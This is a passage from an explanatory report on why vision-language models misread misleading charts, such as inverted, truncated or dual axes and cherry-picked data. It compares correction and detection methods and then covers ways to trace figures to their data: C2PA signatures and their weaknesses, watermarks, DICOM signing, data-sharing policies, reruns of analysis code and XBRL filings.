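Table-based answering raised scores on misleading charts by 15.4 to 19.6 points, depending on the model. On honest charts it lowered scores by up to 8.5 points (8.9 if calculated from the paper's results table), because the extracted tables contained wrong values or omitted information. Redrawing the charts produced significant gains for two of the models and almost none for InternVL2.5. None of the losses from redrawing on honest charts was statistically significant, but with only 124 honest charts, the test could easily miss a real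 loss of a few points.

Redrawing may therefore be no safer than table-based answering. Suppose a share p of the charts a user receives are misleading. By these averages, table-based answering gives more correct answers overall only if

18.4 × p > 7.0 × (1 − p)

which means that p has to exceed about 28%. Redrawing gains less and loses less, and its break-even point is also about 28%. Someone who checks ordinary business charts probably receives a smaller share of misleading ones, and would do better to save either method for charts that already look suspicious. Having the text-only model reason step by step before answering removed most of the loss on honest charts for Qwen2VL and turned it into a small gain for InternVL2.5.

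The warning gained at most 4.9 points, about as little as the general warnings that Li's team gave to web agents, even though it described the actual flaw in each chart. A real user would have to discover that flaw first. The results for axis labels suggest why the warning did so little. In a sample of 30 misleading charts, the models extracted the labels correctly in 20 to 25 cases, yet in at least half of the sample they had the right labels and still gave the wrong answer. Telling a model that an axis runs backwards doesn't help if it still judges by the slope of the line. Adding the table beside the picture failed in much the same way, and the models did better only when the misleading picture was removed.

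The effect of table-based answering also depends on which model answers. GPT-5 mini alone answered 53.2% of the questions on misleading charts correctly. When the weaker Qwen2.5-7B answered from GPT-5 mini's table instead, accuracy fell by 9.1 points on misleading charts and 20.1 on honest ones. With the same change, ChartGemma, a small chart model that extracts tables well but reasons badly, gained more than 23 points on both. A user with a strong model should probably let it answer from its own table, though this experiment didn't test that set-up.

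### Describing the chart before answering

Mahbub and colleagues use two model calls. The first turns the chart into a structured description that includes its type, data values, axis ranges and whether it is drawn in 3D. The description has an optional field for anything unusual, but the prompt doesn't mention deception. The second call answers a question about the chart using both the description and the original image.

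The table shows the average Deception Score, the extra error that misleading versions of a chart cause, measured in steps on a seven-option scale.

| Model | Direct answer | Two stages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.099 | 0.024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.109 | 0.135 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.323 | 0.211 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.422 | 0.228 |
| GPT-4o | 0.502 | 0.255 |
| Pixtral 12B | 0.530 | 0.395 |
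| Qwen3-VL 2B | 0.251 | 0.275 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 0.561 | 0.339 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.638 | 0.513 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 0.621 | 0.365 |

Eight of the ten models improved, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and the smallest Qwen got slightly worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest relative improvement, 76%, but its error was already small. GPT-4o improved more than three times as much in absolute terms, but it was still easier to mislead than Gemini 2.5 Pro had been without help.

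The gains also varied by chart design. Qwen3-VL 32B's score fell from 2.11 to 0.95 on inverted axes but doubled from 0.15 to 0.30 on truncated axes. GPT-4o's score on inverted axes fell only from 1.97 to 1.35, so most of the harm from that design remained.

A lower Deception Score doesn't always mean better reading, because the score would also fall if the description made honest charts harder to read. The results tables give only the difference between performance on honest and misleading charts, but a user who receives mostly honest charts would need both numbers.

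### One inverted chart, three methods

Suppose the report on the blood-pressure trial includes a line chart of how many patients felt dizzy. The count rises from 4 in week 2 to 16 in week 8, but the vertical axis has 0 at the top and 20 at the bottom, so the line slopes down. A model that follows the slope will give the editor the wrong answer, that dizziness became less common.

| Week | Patients with dizziness | Value if read as though 0 were at the bottom |
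|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 4 | 7 | 13 |
| 6 | 11 | 9 |
| 8 | 16 | 4 |

With table-based answering, the model writes out the first two columns, and the text-only model receives the numbers 4, 7, 11 and 16. With no slope to mislead it, the text-only model answers that dizziness became four times as common. With redrawing, the plotting software puts 0 at the bottom by default, so the new line climbs and the model gets the right answer by following the slope.

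In the two-stage method, the description lists the same four values and records that the axis runs from 0 at the top to 20 at the bottom. The second call still receives the image of a falling line, so it has to rely on the description over the picture. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this with an inverted chart in Mahbub's study. Gemini 2.5 Flash also noted the inversion in its description but still answered from the slope.

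All three methods fail if the first step goes wrong. A model that assumes 0 is at the bottom will extract the values in the last column, 16, 13, 9 and 4. The text-only model will then report a fall, and the redrawn chart will show one on a normal axis. The redrawn chart is arguably worse than the original, because a person looking at it can no longer see that anything was unusual.

Such errors are common with small models. InternVL2.5-8B, which misread most charts with inverted axes, recovered a correct table from only 1 of 12 charts with 3D effects and none of 8 with dual axes. In one dual-axis chart, it read both lines against the left axis and then switched to the right axis for the last year. Tonglet's team also examined redrawn versions of 30 misleading charts. Depending on the model, 11 to 13 were fully correct, and 7 to 12 had a suitable design but wrong values.

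Some correct answers from tables were also lucky. In 10 to 20% of a sample of 30 charts, the three models extracted a wrong table but the text-only model still answered correctly. Typically the right answer was that the chart didn't contain enough information, and the text-only model chose it because the faulty table had gaps.

### Misleaders that survive in the table

A chart that omits relevant data can also mislead a model even when extraction works perfectly. Suppose the number of patients with dizziness rose from 4 at the start of a trial to 16 in week 8, then fell to 12 by week 16, and the chart shows only weeks 8 to 16, on an ordinary axis. The extracted table will correctly show a fall from 16 to 12, and a text-only model will report that dizziness declined, although it tripled over the whole trial. Redrawing the chart or converting it to a structured description doesn't help, because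 both use the same incomplete data.

In Tonglet's sample, InternVL2.5-8B extracted correct tables from 4 of 6 charts with cherry-picked data, but the tables contained only the same selected data. When a chart shows only part of a trial, the most a model can do is point that out, if it knows how long the trial lasted.

Extracting the data into a table also fails to correct shuffled dates, because the rows come out in the same misleading order. This is easier to fix, since a program can sort the rows by date before the model answers. *MisVisFix*, which presents a tool for repairing misleading charts, tested prompts that told models to extract the data, sort it and only then answer. With these prompts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 51 of 53 questions correctly on a standard test whose charts were not misleading, compared with an average of about 34 for people. The paper attributes its results to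 the three steps, but it compares them with those of an older model, GPT-4, so much of the improvement may come from using newer models.

### Close-ups and cross-checks

ChartCynics, a system by Zhang and colleagues, combines data extraction with visual inspection. A program crops close-ups of the title, legend and axes, and a model checks them for known misleading features without seeing the question, so that it can't look for evidence to support an answer it has already chosen. Separate software extracts the printed text and numbers. The model then compares the two reports and must explain why the tempting answer is wrong before answering.

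The team tested the system on 305 questions from Misleading ChartQA, which offers a trap answer for each chart.

| Method, all with Qwen3-VL-8B | Correct | Trap answer | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 45.6% | 40.0% | 14.4% |
| Table-based answering | 49.2% | 29.5% | 21.3% |
| Redrawn chart | 44.3% | 35.4% | 20.3% |
| ChartCynics, no extra training | 60.7% | 24.3% | 15.1% |
| ChartCynics, with training | 74.4% | 11.2% | 14.4% |

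Table-based answering reduced trap answers here by more than 10 points, but it also added nearly 7 points of new errors, which cancelled most of the benefit. This result may be a better guide to newer models than the large gains in Tonglet's experiment, where the models initially scored below random guessing.

Without extra training, ChartCynics also raised the score of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, from 70.5% to 81.3%. The trained version of the Qwen system learned from charts in the same collection as the test, but its score also rose on 110 charts from other studies, from 35.5% to 64.6%. In the ChartAttack study, by contrast, fine-tuning helped only with charts from the same dataset.

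In a second experiment, adding close-ups to an ordinary prompt cut other errors from 20.7% to 15.4% but left trap answers unchanged at 27.2%. The sharper detail helped the model read the chart but didn't make it less likely to be misled. Qwen3-VL-8B's starting accuracy in this experiment was 52.1% instead of 45.6%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Measured from the higher figure, untrained ChartCynics raises accuracy by 8.5 points instead of 15.

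Zhang and colleagues also conclude that the system doesn't make a model too likely to treat honest charts as misleading. The system scored 94.3% on 122 honest charts, compared with 88.5% for ChartMoE, a specialised chart model. But they don't report how Qwen3-VL-8B scored on those charts without the system, so the system may have lowered that model's accuracy.

### Zooming, measuring and running code

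ChartCynics uses a fixed program to decide what to crop, while several newer systems let the model decide. The model in *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026) can enlarge any region and run Python code on the image, and its instructions forbid non-trivial mental arithmetic. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) describes a model that has a similar zoom tool and is supposed to answer "cannot be determined" if the image lacks what the question asks about. That answer would be right for many charts with selective data.

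Other tools take measurements from the image. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, includes a ruler for lengths, angles and areas, a colour picker that samples up to 50 points, and a tool that extracts a chart's data. *ChartAgent* (2025) and *PixelCraft* (2025) were built specifically for charts. ChartAgent's tools can crop out the legend or match axis values to pixel positions. In PixelCraft, a planning model chooses one tool at a time and tries another if the first fails.

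Measurement should be a good defence against inverted and truncated axes, because the calculation takes the direction and starting point of the axis from its labels. If two tick labels v₁ and v₂ sit at pixel rows r₁ and r₂, then a point at row r has the value

v₁ + (r − r₁) × (v₂ − v₁) ÷ (r₂ − r₁)

Suppose the dizziness chart has the label 0 at row 100 and the label 20 at row 500, and the line ends at row 420. The line's final value is 0 + 320 × 20 ÷ 400 = 16, which is correct even though the axis is upside down. A ruler can also reveal a bar whose height doesn't match its printed value, and a colour picker can distinguish two shades on a map that look almost the same.

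The calculation still relies on the model to choose the right labels. On a dual-axis chart, measuring a line against the wrong axis gives a precise but false value. The formula also assumes evenly spaced values, so it fails on a logarithmic scale unless the code adjusts for it. Tools helped greatly with the honest charts in Chartography, but no paired test appears to have measured how much they help with misleading ones yet. Given Zhang's result with close-ups, such a test should count trap answers separately from other errors.

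### Finding the charts that need correcting

Corrections can make models worse at reading honest charts, so Tonglet and colleagues suggest applying them only to charts that a detector flags as misleading. A good detector could also pick the correction method, for example by avoiding table extraction for charts with dual axes.

*Is this chart lying to me?* tests how well current detectors spot misleading charts. Its main dataset, Misviz, has 2,604 real charts, about 70% of them misleading. The misleading charts come from Lo's collection and two websites where people post bad charts, and most of the rest come from an online forum for good charts. The 12 types of misleader include truncated, inverted and dual axes, 3D effects, uneven tick marks, and bars or slices that don't match their labels. Even annotators with PhDs reached only moderate agreement on which misleaders a chart had (0.53 on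 a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance).

A companion collection, Misviz-synth, has 57,665 charts that a program drew from Our World in Data tables, each with one misleader or none. These charts are suitable for training detectors because their exact contents are known.

The researchers compared three kinds of detector. Multimodal models received definitions of the misleaders but no examples. A chart linter, a program that checks a chart against fixed design rules, looked for six of the 12 misleaders. A classifier trained on the synthetic charts used each chart's image and extracted axes. The specificities in the table were calculated from the reported accuracy, precision and sensitivity. "Named" is the share of misleading charts for which the detector listed exactly the right misleaders.

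| Detector | Real: sensitivity | Real: specificity | Real: named | Synthetic: sensitivity | Synthetic: specificity | Synthetic: named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 90% | 69% | 59% | 69% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94% | 61% | 54% | 77% | 49% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 87% | 41% | 27% | 90% | 27% | 29% |
| Linter | 20% | 73% | 7% | 50% | 99% | 48% |
| Trained classifier | 92% | 30% | 12% | 93% | 37% | 70% |

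OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 did best on real charts, but even o3 flagged almost a third of the non-misleading ones as misleading. If one chart in ten were misleading, only about a quarter of o3's flags would be correct. The trained classifier flagged about 70% of the non-misleading charts, so it is nearly useless as a filter.

About half of the GPT-4.1 errors that the researchers examined came from misapplying a definition. For example, the model labelled charts "dual axis" because they had several lines, although they had only one vertical axis. On real charts, another third came from misjudging the size of bars and slices, and a measuring tool could plausibly help with those errors.

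### Why linters fail on real charts

Early linters needed the data or code behind a chart. The Misviz linter works from the image instead. It uses a model called DePlot to list each tick mark's label and position, then applies simple rules. For instance, it counts a vertical axis that starts above zero as truncated. If the labels 0, 10, 20 and 50 are evenly spaced, it reports inconsistent ticks, because the last gap covers 30 units and the others cover 10.

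DePlot reads the ticks on synthetic charts well because its training charts came from the same program. Giving the linter the true axis data instead of DePlot's output raised its sensitivity only from 50% to 52%. DePlot often misreads the axes of real charts, which come in many more styles and languages and are sometimes photographs of a screen or a printed page. A single wrong tick label can make the linter miss a misleading feature or flag one that isn't there. The linter flagged 20% of the misleading real charts and about 27% of the honest ones, so a flag was weak evidence that a chart was honest.

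Better axis reading would solve only part of the problem. The six misleaders that the linter covers affect 42% of the synthetic charts, or about two thirds of the misleading ones. In Misviz they affect at most 22% of the charts, so even a linter that applied its rules perfectly would miss around two thirds of the misleading ones. The two most common misleaders in Misviz, sizes that don't match the labels and 3D effects, can't be detected from a list of tick marks. The rules also ignore context, so they would flag a blood-pressure chart whose axis sensibly starts at 140.

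Linters are most useful to the person making a chart, because that person's software already has the exact axes and data. In *De-rendering, Reasoning, and Repairing Charts with Vision-Language Models*, Bonás, Sinnona and colleagues (2026) try to give the same advantage to people who have only the image. Their system converts a chart image into plotting code, and a language model criticises the code and suggests changes for the user to accept or reject. It produced 10,452 suggestions for 1,000 charts. The researchers showed that the suggestions fall into sensible groups, such as axis formatting and colour contrast, but did not show how many were correct. The conversion also works less well on scans and charts from publications, which are the images a checker is most likely to receive.

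### Combining detection with repair

MisVisFix is a single tool that detects, explains and corrects problems in misleading charts. Claude 3.7 extracts the data, and both Claude and GPT-4.5 check the chart for all 74 problems that Lo's team identified. The tool sorts the problems it finds by severity, marks them on the chart and has each model write code for a corrected version.

Its developers tested it on 360 misleading charts and 90 sound ones. They report a precision of 0.94 and a sensitivity of 0.98. The F1 score combines the two:

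F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity ÷ (precision + sensitivity) = 0.96

Plain prompts to the same models scored 0.69. VizLinter, a rule-based linter, scored 0.61 on about a third of the charts, those for which the developers could rebuild the code it needs.

These results look much better than those of other detectors, but there are reasons to expect worse performance in ordinary use. Four in five of the test charts were misleading, which left few sound charts that could produce false alarms. The misleading charts also came from the collection that Lo's team used to define the 74 problems, and the prompts list those same problems. In the study by Seto and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, reported almost one false misleader per corrected chart.

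Detection is harder still when nobody tells the model what to look for. In *True (VIS) Lies*, Blasilli and Angelini (2026) showed 16 models 2,336 tweets with charts about COVID-19, half of them misleading, and told the models only that a chart might or might not mislead. They scored the verdicts by correlation with the true labels, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average score was 0.113, and GPT-5.4 did best at 0.231, which corresponds to about 62% accuracy if its errors were evenly balanced. Many of these tweets mislead through faulty reasoning, which Misviz leaves out.

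The F1 score for MisVisFix measures how well it detects problems, not whether the corrected charts contain the right values. If the models misread a bar, the new chart can look tidy but contain a wrong number, as in Tonglet's redrawing experiment. For cases where extraction fails, MisVisFix has a panel where users can upload the original dataset so the models can redraw the chart from the actual numbers.

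## How can a figure be traced back to its data?

Some checks use evidence from outside the image, because redrawing a chart from its image can't correct a misread value or expose invented data. A signed record can show where a file came from and whether anyone has changed it since. With the original measurements or a company's filed accounts, a checker can redraw the figure without relying on the image.

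### How a signature exposes one changed pixel

A signed record depends on a hash, a short number that a program calculates from a whole file. A toy version uses four pixels from the blood-pressure chart, with values 255, 255, 0 and 255. It starts from zero and, for each pixel, multiplies the running total by 31, adds the pixel's value, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 997. The totals are 255, 184, 719 and 610, and the last one is the hash.

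1. **Hash the file.** The researcher's software calculates 610.
2. **Sign the hash.** The software holds a secret number, its private key. In a common method called RSA, a signer whose private key is 463 raises the hash to the power of 463, divides by 1,147 and keeps the remainder, 301. This is the signature, which the software stores with the image.
3. **Log any edit.** If the researcher crops the chart in a program that supports such records, the program notes the crop, keeps the earlier record, hashes the cropped file and signs the new record with its own key.
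4. **Verify.** The journal's software hashes the file it received. It also raises the signature to the power of 7, the signer's public key, divides by 1,147 and keeps the remainder. For the uncropped chart, 301⁷ leaves 610, which matches the hash.

Anyone can verify with the public numbers, but signing requires the private key. (With numbers this small, anyone could work out the private key. Real keys have hundreds of digits.)

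Suppose someone changes the first pixel from 255 to 254. The totals become 254, 153, 755 and 729. The signature still gives 610, so the check fails, although no person could see the difference. A forger could look for a change that keeps the hash at 610. This is easy when only 997 values are possible, but SHA-256, a common hash, has about 10⁷⁷ possible values.

Harmless changes also break the match. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out that recompressing an image or converting its format changes the hash even if the picture looks the same. A failed check shows that the file differs from the signed one, so the failure is weak evidence of forgery.

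### Provenance records in 2026

The main industry standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. C2PA (2025) divides each record into assertions (statements such as "created" or "edited"), a claim that connects them to the signer, and the signature. Every record must list the actions taken and include a hash or similar link to the file. The verifying software checks whether the signer is on a list of trusted signers.

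Leica released the first consumer camera with C2PA records in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Adobe's design software and some image generators now attach C2PA records too. *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (Gregory, 2026) lists Google, OpenAI and TikTok among the standard's users. Apple introduced its own system in September 2026 with the iPhone 18 Pro. If the user turns it on, the camera's sensor signs the raw pixel data before any processing, and Apple's servers can later produce a viewable copy signed by Apple.

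These are mostly tools for photographs and generated pictures. A chart exported from statistics software would normally have no record. Even when a record exists, screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove it. There appears to be no published estimate of the share of images in circulation that still have one.

Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, found several weaknesses in the C2PA system itself:

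- **Unprotected parts of a file.** In its own explainer, C2PA says that any alteration, however insignificant, breaks the match. But the standard allows a signer to leave some parts of a file out of the hash. Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves out the location, so the researchers could change it, and a verification tool displayed the false location without a warning.
- **Cancelled certificates.** Someone used a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one tool still called the signature valid and another called it invalid. Neither mentioned the revocation.
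- **Expiry.** An image from an Arizona government pilot passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed.

C2PA uses timestamps from a trusted service to deal with expiry, but Golaszewski's team could replace them without detection. The January 2026 version of the standard includes some of the team's suggestions. The researchers still advise against relying on C2PA for financial disclosures, journalism or legal evidence.

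Records can also expose people. Masnick, on the technology site Techdirt, describes a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS. A filmmaker wants to send footage to reporters anonymously but has given her name and email address to C2PA-enabled editing software. A lab member who leaks an original image could face a similar risk.

### Watermarks in generated images and charts

A watermark is a pattern of small pixel changes that a matching detector can recognise. Because it is part of the picture, it can survive a screenshot that removes a signed record. Google's SynthID, for example, watermarks AI-generated content. A watermark holds much less information than a signed record. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) explains that a watermark can still lead a checker to a fuller record stored elsewhere.

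A generator's watermark is good evidence that an AI model made or changed an image. A missing watermark is very weak evidence that no model was involved, because heavy processing may have destroyed it or the forger may have used a model that doesn't add one. A watermark and a signed record can both pass their own checks and still contradict each other, which gives a reviewer a specific reason to investigate.

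A publisher can protect a genuine chart with a different kind of watermark. *VizDefender* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) embeds a faint pattern designed to survive compression but break wherever someone edits the picture. Five volunteers edited 100 watermarked charts, for example by changing values or colours. The system's F1 score for marking the edited areas was 0.83. Two forensic tools that look for traces of editing without a watermark scored 0.09 and 0.05, probably because they are designed for photographs. On unedited charts, VizDefender wrongly marked 0.07% of the image as edited.

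A watermark can help trace a chart back to its data only if someone adds it before the chart circulates. *VisGuard* (2025), which hides data in a chart for later retrieval, argues that websites should add the watermark at the source, because people who share charts have little reason to.

### Signatures on medical scans

DICOM, the standard format for medical scans, has its own signatures. The technician or doctor who approves a scan can have the software sign it. Later users can then check that the pixel data have not changed since approval (DICOM, 2024). If someone added a tumour afterwards, as Mirsky's team did, this check would fail.

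The signer chooses which parts of the file to cover, according to LEADTOOLS's *Working with DICOM Digital Signatures*. If a signature covers only the pixels, someone could put another patient's name on the scan and the signature would still match. The DICOM standard also permits the older hashes MD5 and SHA-1, but researchers have made pairs of different files with the same hash under each, so a hospital should choose the newer SHA-2 family.

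Few hospitals seem to use these signatures routinely, though there is no reliable count for 2026. An older review, *Cybersecurity Challenges for PACS and Medical Imaging*, found that many protections for hospital image archives were not commonly used. In March 2026, RSNA still listed signing images at capture as a recommendation. Diagnostic Imaging's *Avoiding Hacked DICOM Images* advises that receiving systems should warn users when a signature is missing or fails verification. Without such a warning, an attacker could avoid detection by deleting the signature.

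### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature shows who or what signed a file and whether the protected parts have changed since. A misleading or fabricated chart can still pass this check. For example, the researcher could draw the blood-pressure chart with an axis starting at 140 and then sign it, or sign a chart of patients who never existed.

Even a signature from a camera shows only what reached the sensor. Developers quoted in InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) objected that a user could photograph a screen. For example, an insurance customer could take a genuine, signed photograph of a generated picture of a dented car. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* offers a check that the subject was three-dimensional. Gregory notes that Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether its fraud checks look for photographed screens.

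A missing record is very weak evidence of forgery while so few genuine images have one. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 photographs, of which 50 are forged. All the forgeries lack a valid record, but so do 90% of the 950 genuine photographs. Of the 905 photographs without a valid record, 5.5% are forged, compared with 5% of all the photographs. If 90% of the genuine photographs had valid records, only 145 photographs would lack one, and about a third of those would be forged.

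### Getting the original data

Checking whether a chart is fair requires the numbers behind it. The *Data Availability* policy of PLOS, a large open-access publisher, requires authors to share the values used to build graphs and the points extracted from images. PLOS Biology, PLOS ONE and four other PLOS journals also require original, uncropped images of every blot and gel before they accept a paper. Cell Press journals ask for uncropped blots in the supplementary material, according to Bio-Rad's magazine Bioradiations.

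PLOS Biology's *Code Availability* requires authors who submit papers from 1 January 2026 to publish any code they wrote that others need to reproduce the findings, unless they have a legal or ethical reason not to. They must also give editors and reviewers access to the code from submission. The journal may reject a paper if the code is central to it and the authors can't share it. Authors remain responsible for the code's quality, and reviewers may choose whether to examine it, so publication doesn't guarantee that anyone else has run the code.

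Many authors promise only to provide data on request. Archer, Barks and colleagues (2025), in *Data sharing statements*, emailed 419 authors of clinical studies who had made this promise. Only 43, or 10%, said they were able and willing to share. The abstract gives 31% because it counts only the 137 authors who replied. It also says that these authors "provided access", although the researchers never asked anyone to send data. Times Higher Education's *Tackle 'weak' enforcement of data sharing rules, journals told* mentions a 2022 study in which 7% of authors kept such a promise.

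Editors have more leverage before publication. In *No raw data, no science*, Miyakawa describes asking for raw data on 41 manuscripts submitted to *Molecular Brain*. The authors withdrew 21 of them without providing any. Miyakawa had picked manuscripts with suspicious features, such as results that looked too beautiful to be true, so the withdrawal rate for ordinary papers is probably lower. Authors may also have innocent reasons for refusing, such as lacking patients' consent to share their data.

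### Running the analysis again

An editor who has the trial's data table can average each group's readings, plot the averages on a sensible axis and compare the result with the printed chart. If the authors adjusted the readings first, for example for patients' ages, the editor also needs their code. The editor then installs the software versions the authors used, runs the code on the same data, and compares the new values with the published ones before comparing the charts.

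Old code often fails to run. *Computational Reproducibility of R Code Supplements on OSF* (2025) cites a study of 10,388 notebooks (documents that combine code with its results) from biomedical papers. Only 11.6% ran without errors, even though all the software they listed had installed. A notebook that runs may still give a different result. *A Study of Scientific Computational Notebook Quality* (2026) cites an earlier study in which 24% of notebooks ran but only 4% gave the same output.

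People can do much better at reproducing results if they have the right materials and take time to fix problems. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) summarises attempts to reproduce results from 143 papers in the social and behavioural sciences.

| What the checkers had | Precise match | At least an approximate match |
|---|---|---|
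| Original data and code | 77% | 91% |
| Data they had to rebuild from public sources | 11% | 38% |
| All 143 papers | 54% | 74% |

An approximate match means an effect within 15% of the original, so for a fall of 6 points in blood pressure, anything from 5.1 to 6.9 would count.

The main limitation was access to data. *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* started with 600 papers. Of these, 144 had available data, and the researchers obtained source data for another 38. If all 182 had matched at the same rate as those tested, the researchers would have confirmed precise results for about 98 papers, or 16% of the original sample.

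AI agents can now do some of this work, but their success depends heavily on the task. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) divides 20 papers into 2,190 small claims. *RECLAIM* (2026) covers machine-learning papers, and *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) covers social science. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) sets 93 tasks across 12 research areas.

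| Study | Setting | Best or reported agent's success |
|---|---|---|
| *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* | Data tables and documentation | 77.4% of claims |
| *RECLAIM* | Code, data and trained models | 41% of papers |
| *RECLAIM* | No code | 15% of papers |
| *Read the Paper, Write the Code* | No original code | Over 40% of the coefficients produced, exactly |
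| Wu and colleagues | Simulations and other technical workflows | 14% of tasks in full |

These rates are for claims, coefficients, papers and tasks, so they give only a rough idea of how often a redrawn figure would match. GPT-5.6 Sol, which achieved the 77.4% rate, failed on 420 claims. The researchers attributed 251 of these failures to data problems and 48 to the agent's own mistakes. A failed rerun is therefore a reason to ask the authors questions, not evidence that they made up the result.

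A successful rerun also has limits, because it uses the same measurements. In the same research programme as the 143 papers, other teams repeated 164 studies with new data, and only 49% of the original findings held up by the usual statistical test.

### From a filed revenue figure to a bar

Company charts are often easier to rebuild. The US Securities and Exchange Commission requires listed companies to tag the numbers in their financial statements in a format called XBRL. Software can read from each tag what the number measures, which period it covers and what unit it is in.

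Suppose a company reports revenue of $400 million for 2024 and $412 million for 2025, and its investor presentation shows the two figures as bars on an axis that starts at $390 million. A checker could proceed as follows:

1. Find the revenue tag in the company's annual filing and read both values. The filing may display 412 with a note that amounts are in millions, but the tag includes the scale, so software reads $412,000,000.
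2. Confirm that the chart covers the same periods and the whole company, not one division. If a later filing restated the 2024 figure, decide which version the chart should use.
3. Calculate the true change, which is 12 ÷ 400 = 3%.
4. Measure the printed bars. They stand 10 and 22 units above the start of the axis, so the second is 120% taller. The lie factor is 120 ÷ 3 = 40.
5. Redraw the bars from zero. If the 2024 bar is 8 cm tall, the 2025 bar should be 8 × 412 ÷ 400 = 8.24 cm.

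The redrawn chart shows slight revenue growth, whereas revenue in the original seems to have more than doubled. A program could repeat these steps for thousands of companies at little cost.

Tagging covers less than this example suggests. Companies tag their financial statements but not their charts, and many charts show figures with no standard tag, such as customer numbers or "adjusted" profit. Companies can also create their own tags, which makes automatic matching harder, and they sometimes tag a number wrongly. A bar redrawn from false accounts will also be false.

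### What each check catches

| Check | Misleading design | Pixel perturbation | False text | Altered or generated image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed record | No | If someone added it after signing | If someone added it to the image after signing | Edits after signing, and generated images with an honest record |
| Generator's watermark | No | No | No | Generated images, if the model adds a watermark |
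| Original data or images | Yes | Yes, by comparing the model's reading with the data | If the data contradict it | Usually, unless the originals are also fake |
| Rerun code | Yes | Yes, in the same way | If the results contradict it | Altered charts, but not invented data |
| Tagged company filing | For tagged figures | For tagged figures | For tagged figures | For charts of tagged figures |

Software can verify a signature almost instantly, so a hospital or insurer could check every file. Most of the effort falls on the companies that build signing into their devices and programs. Looking up a tagged revenue figure is also quick. Obtaining a scientist's data may take several emails, and repairing old code can take far longer, so a journal may have to limit reruns to the figures that support a paper's main claim.
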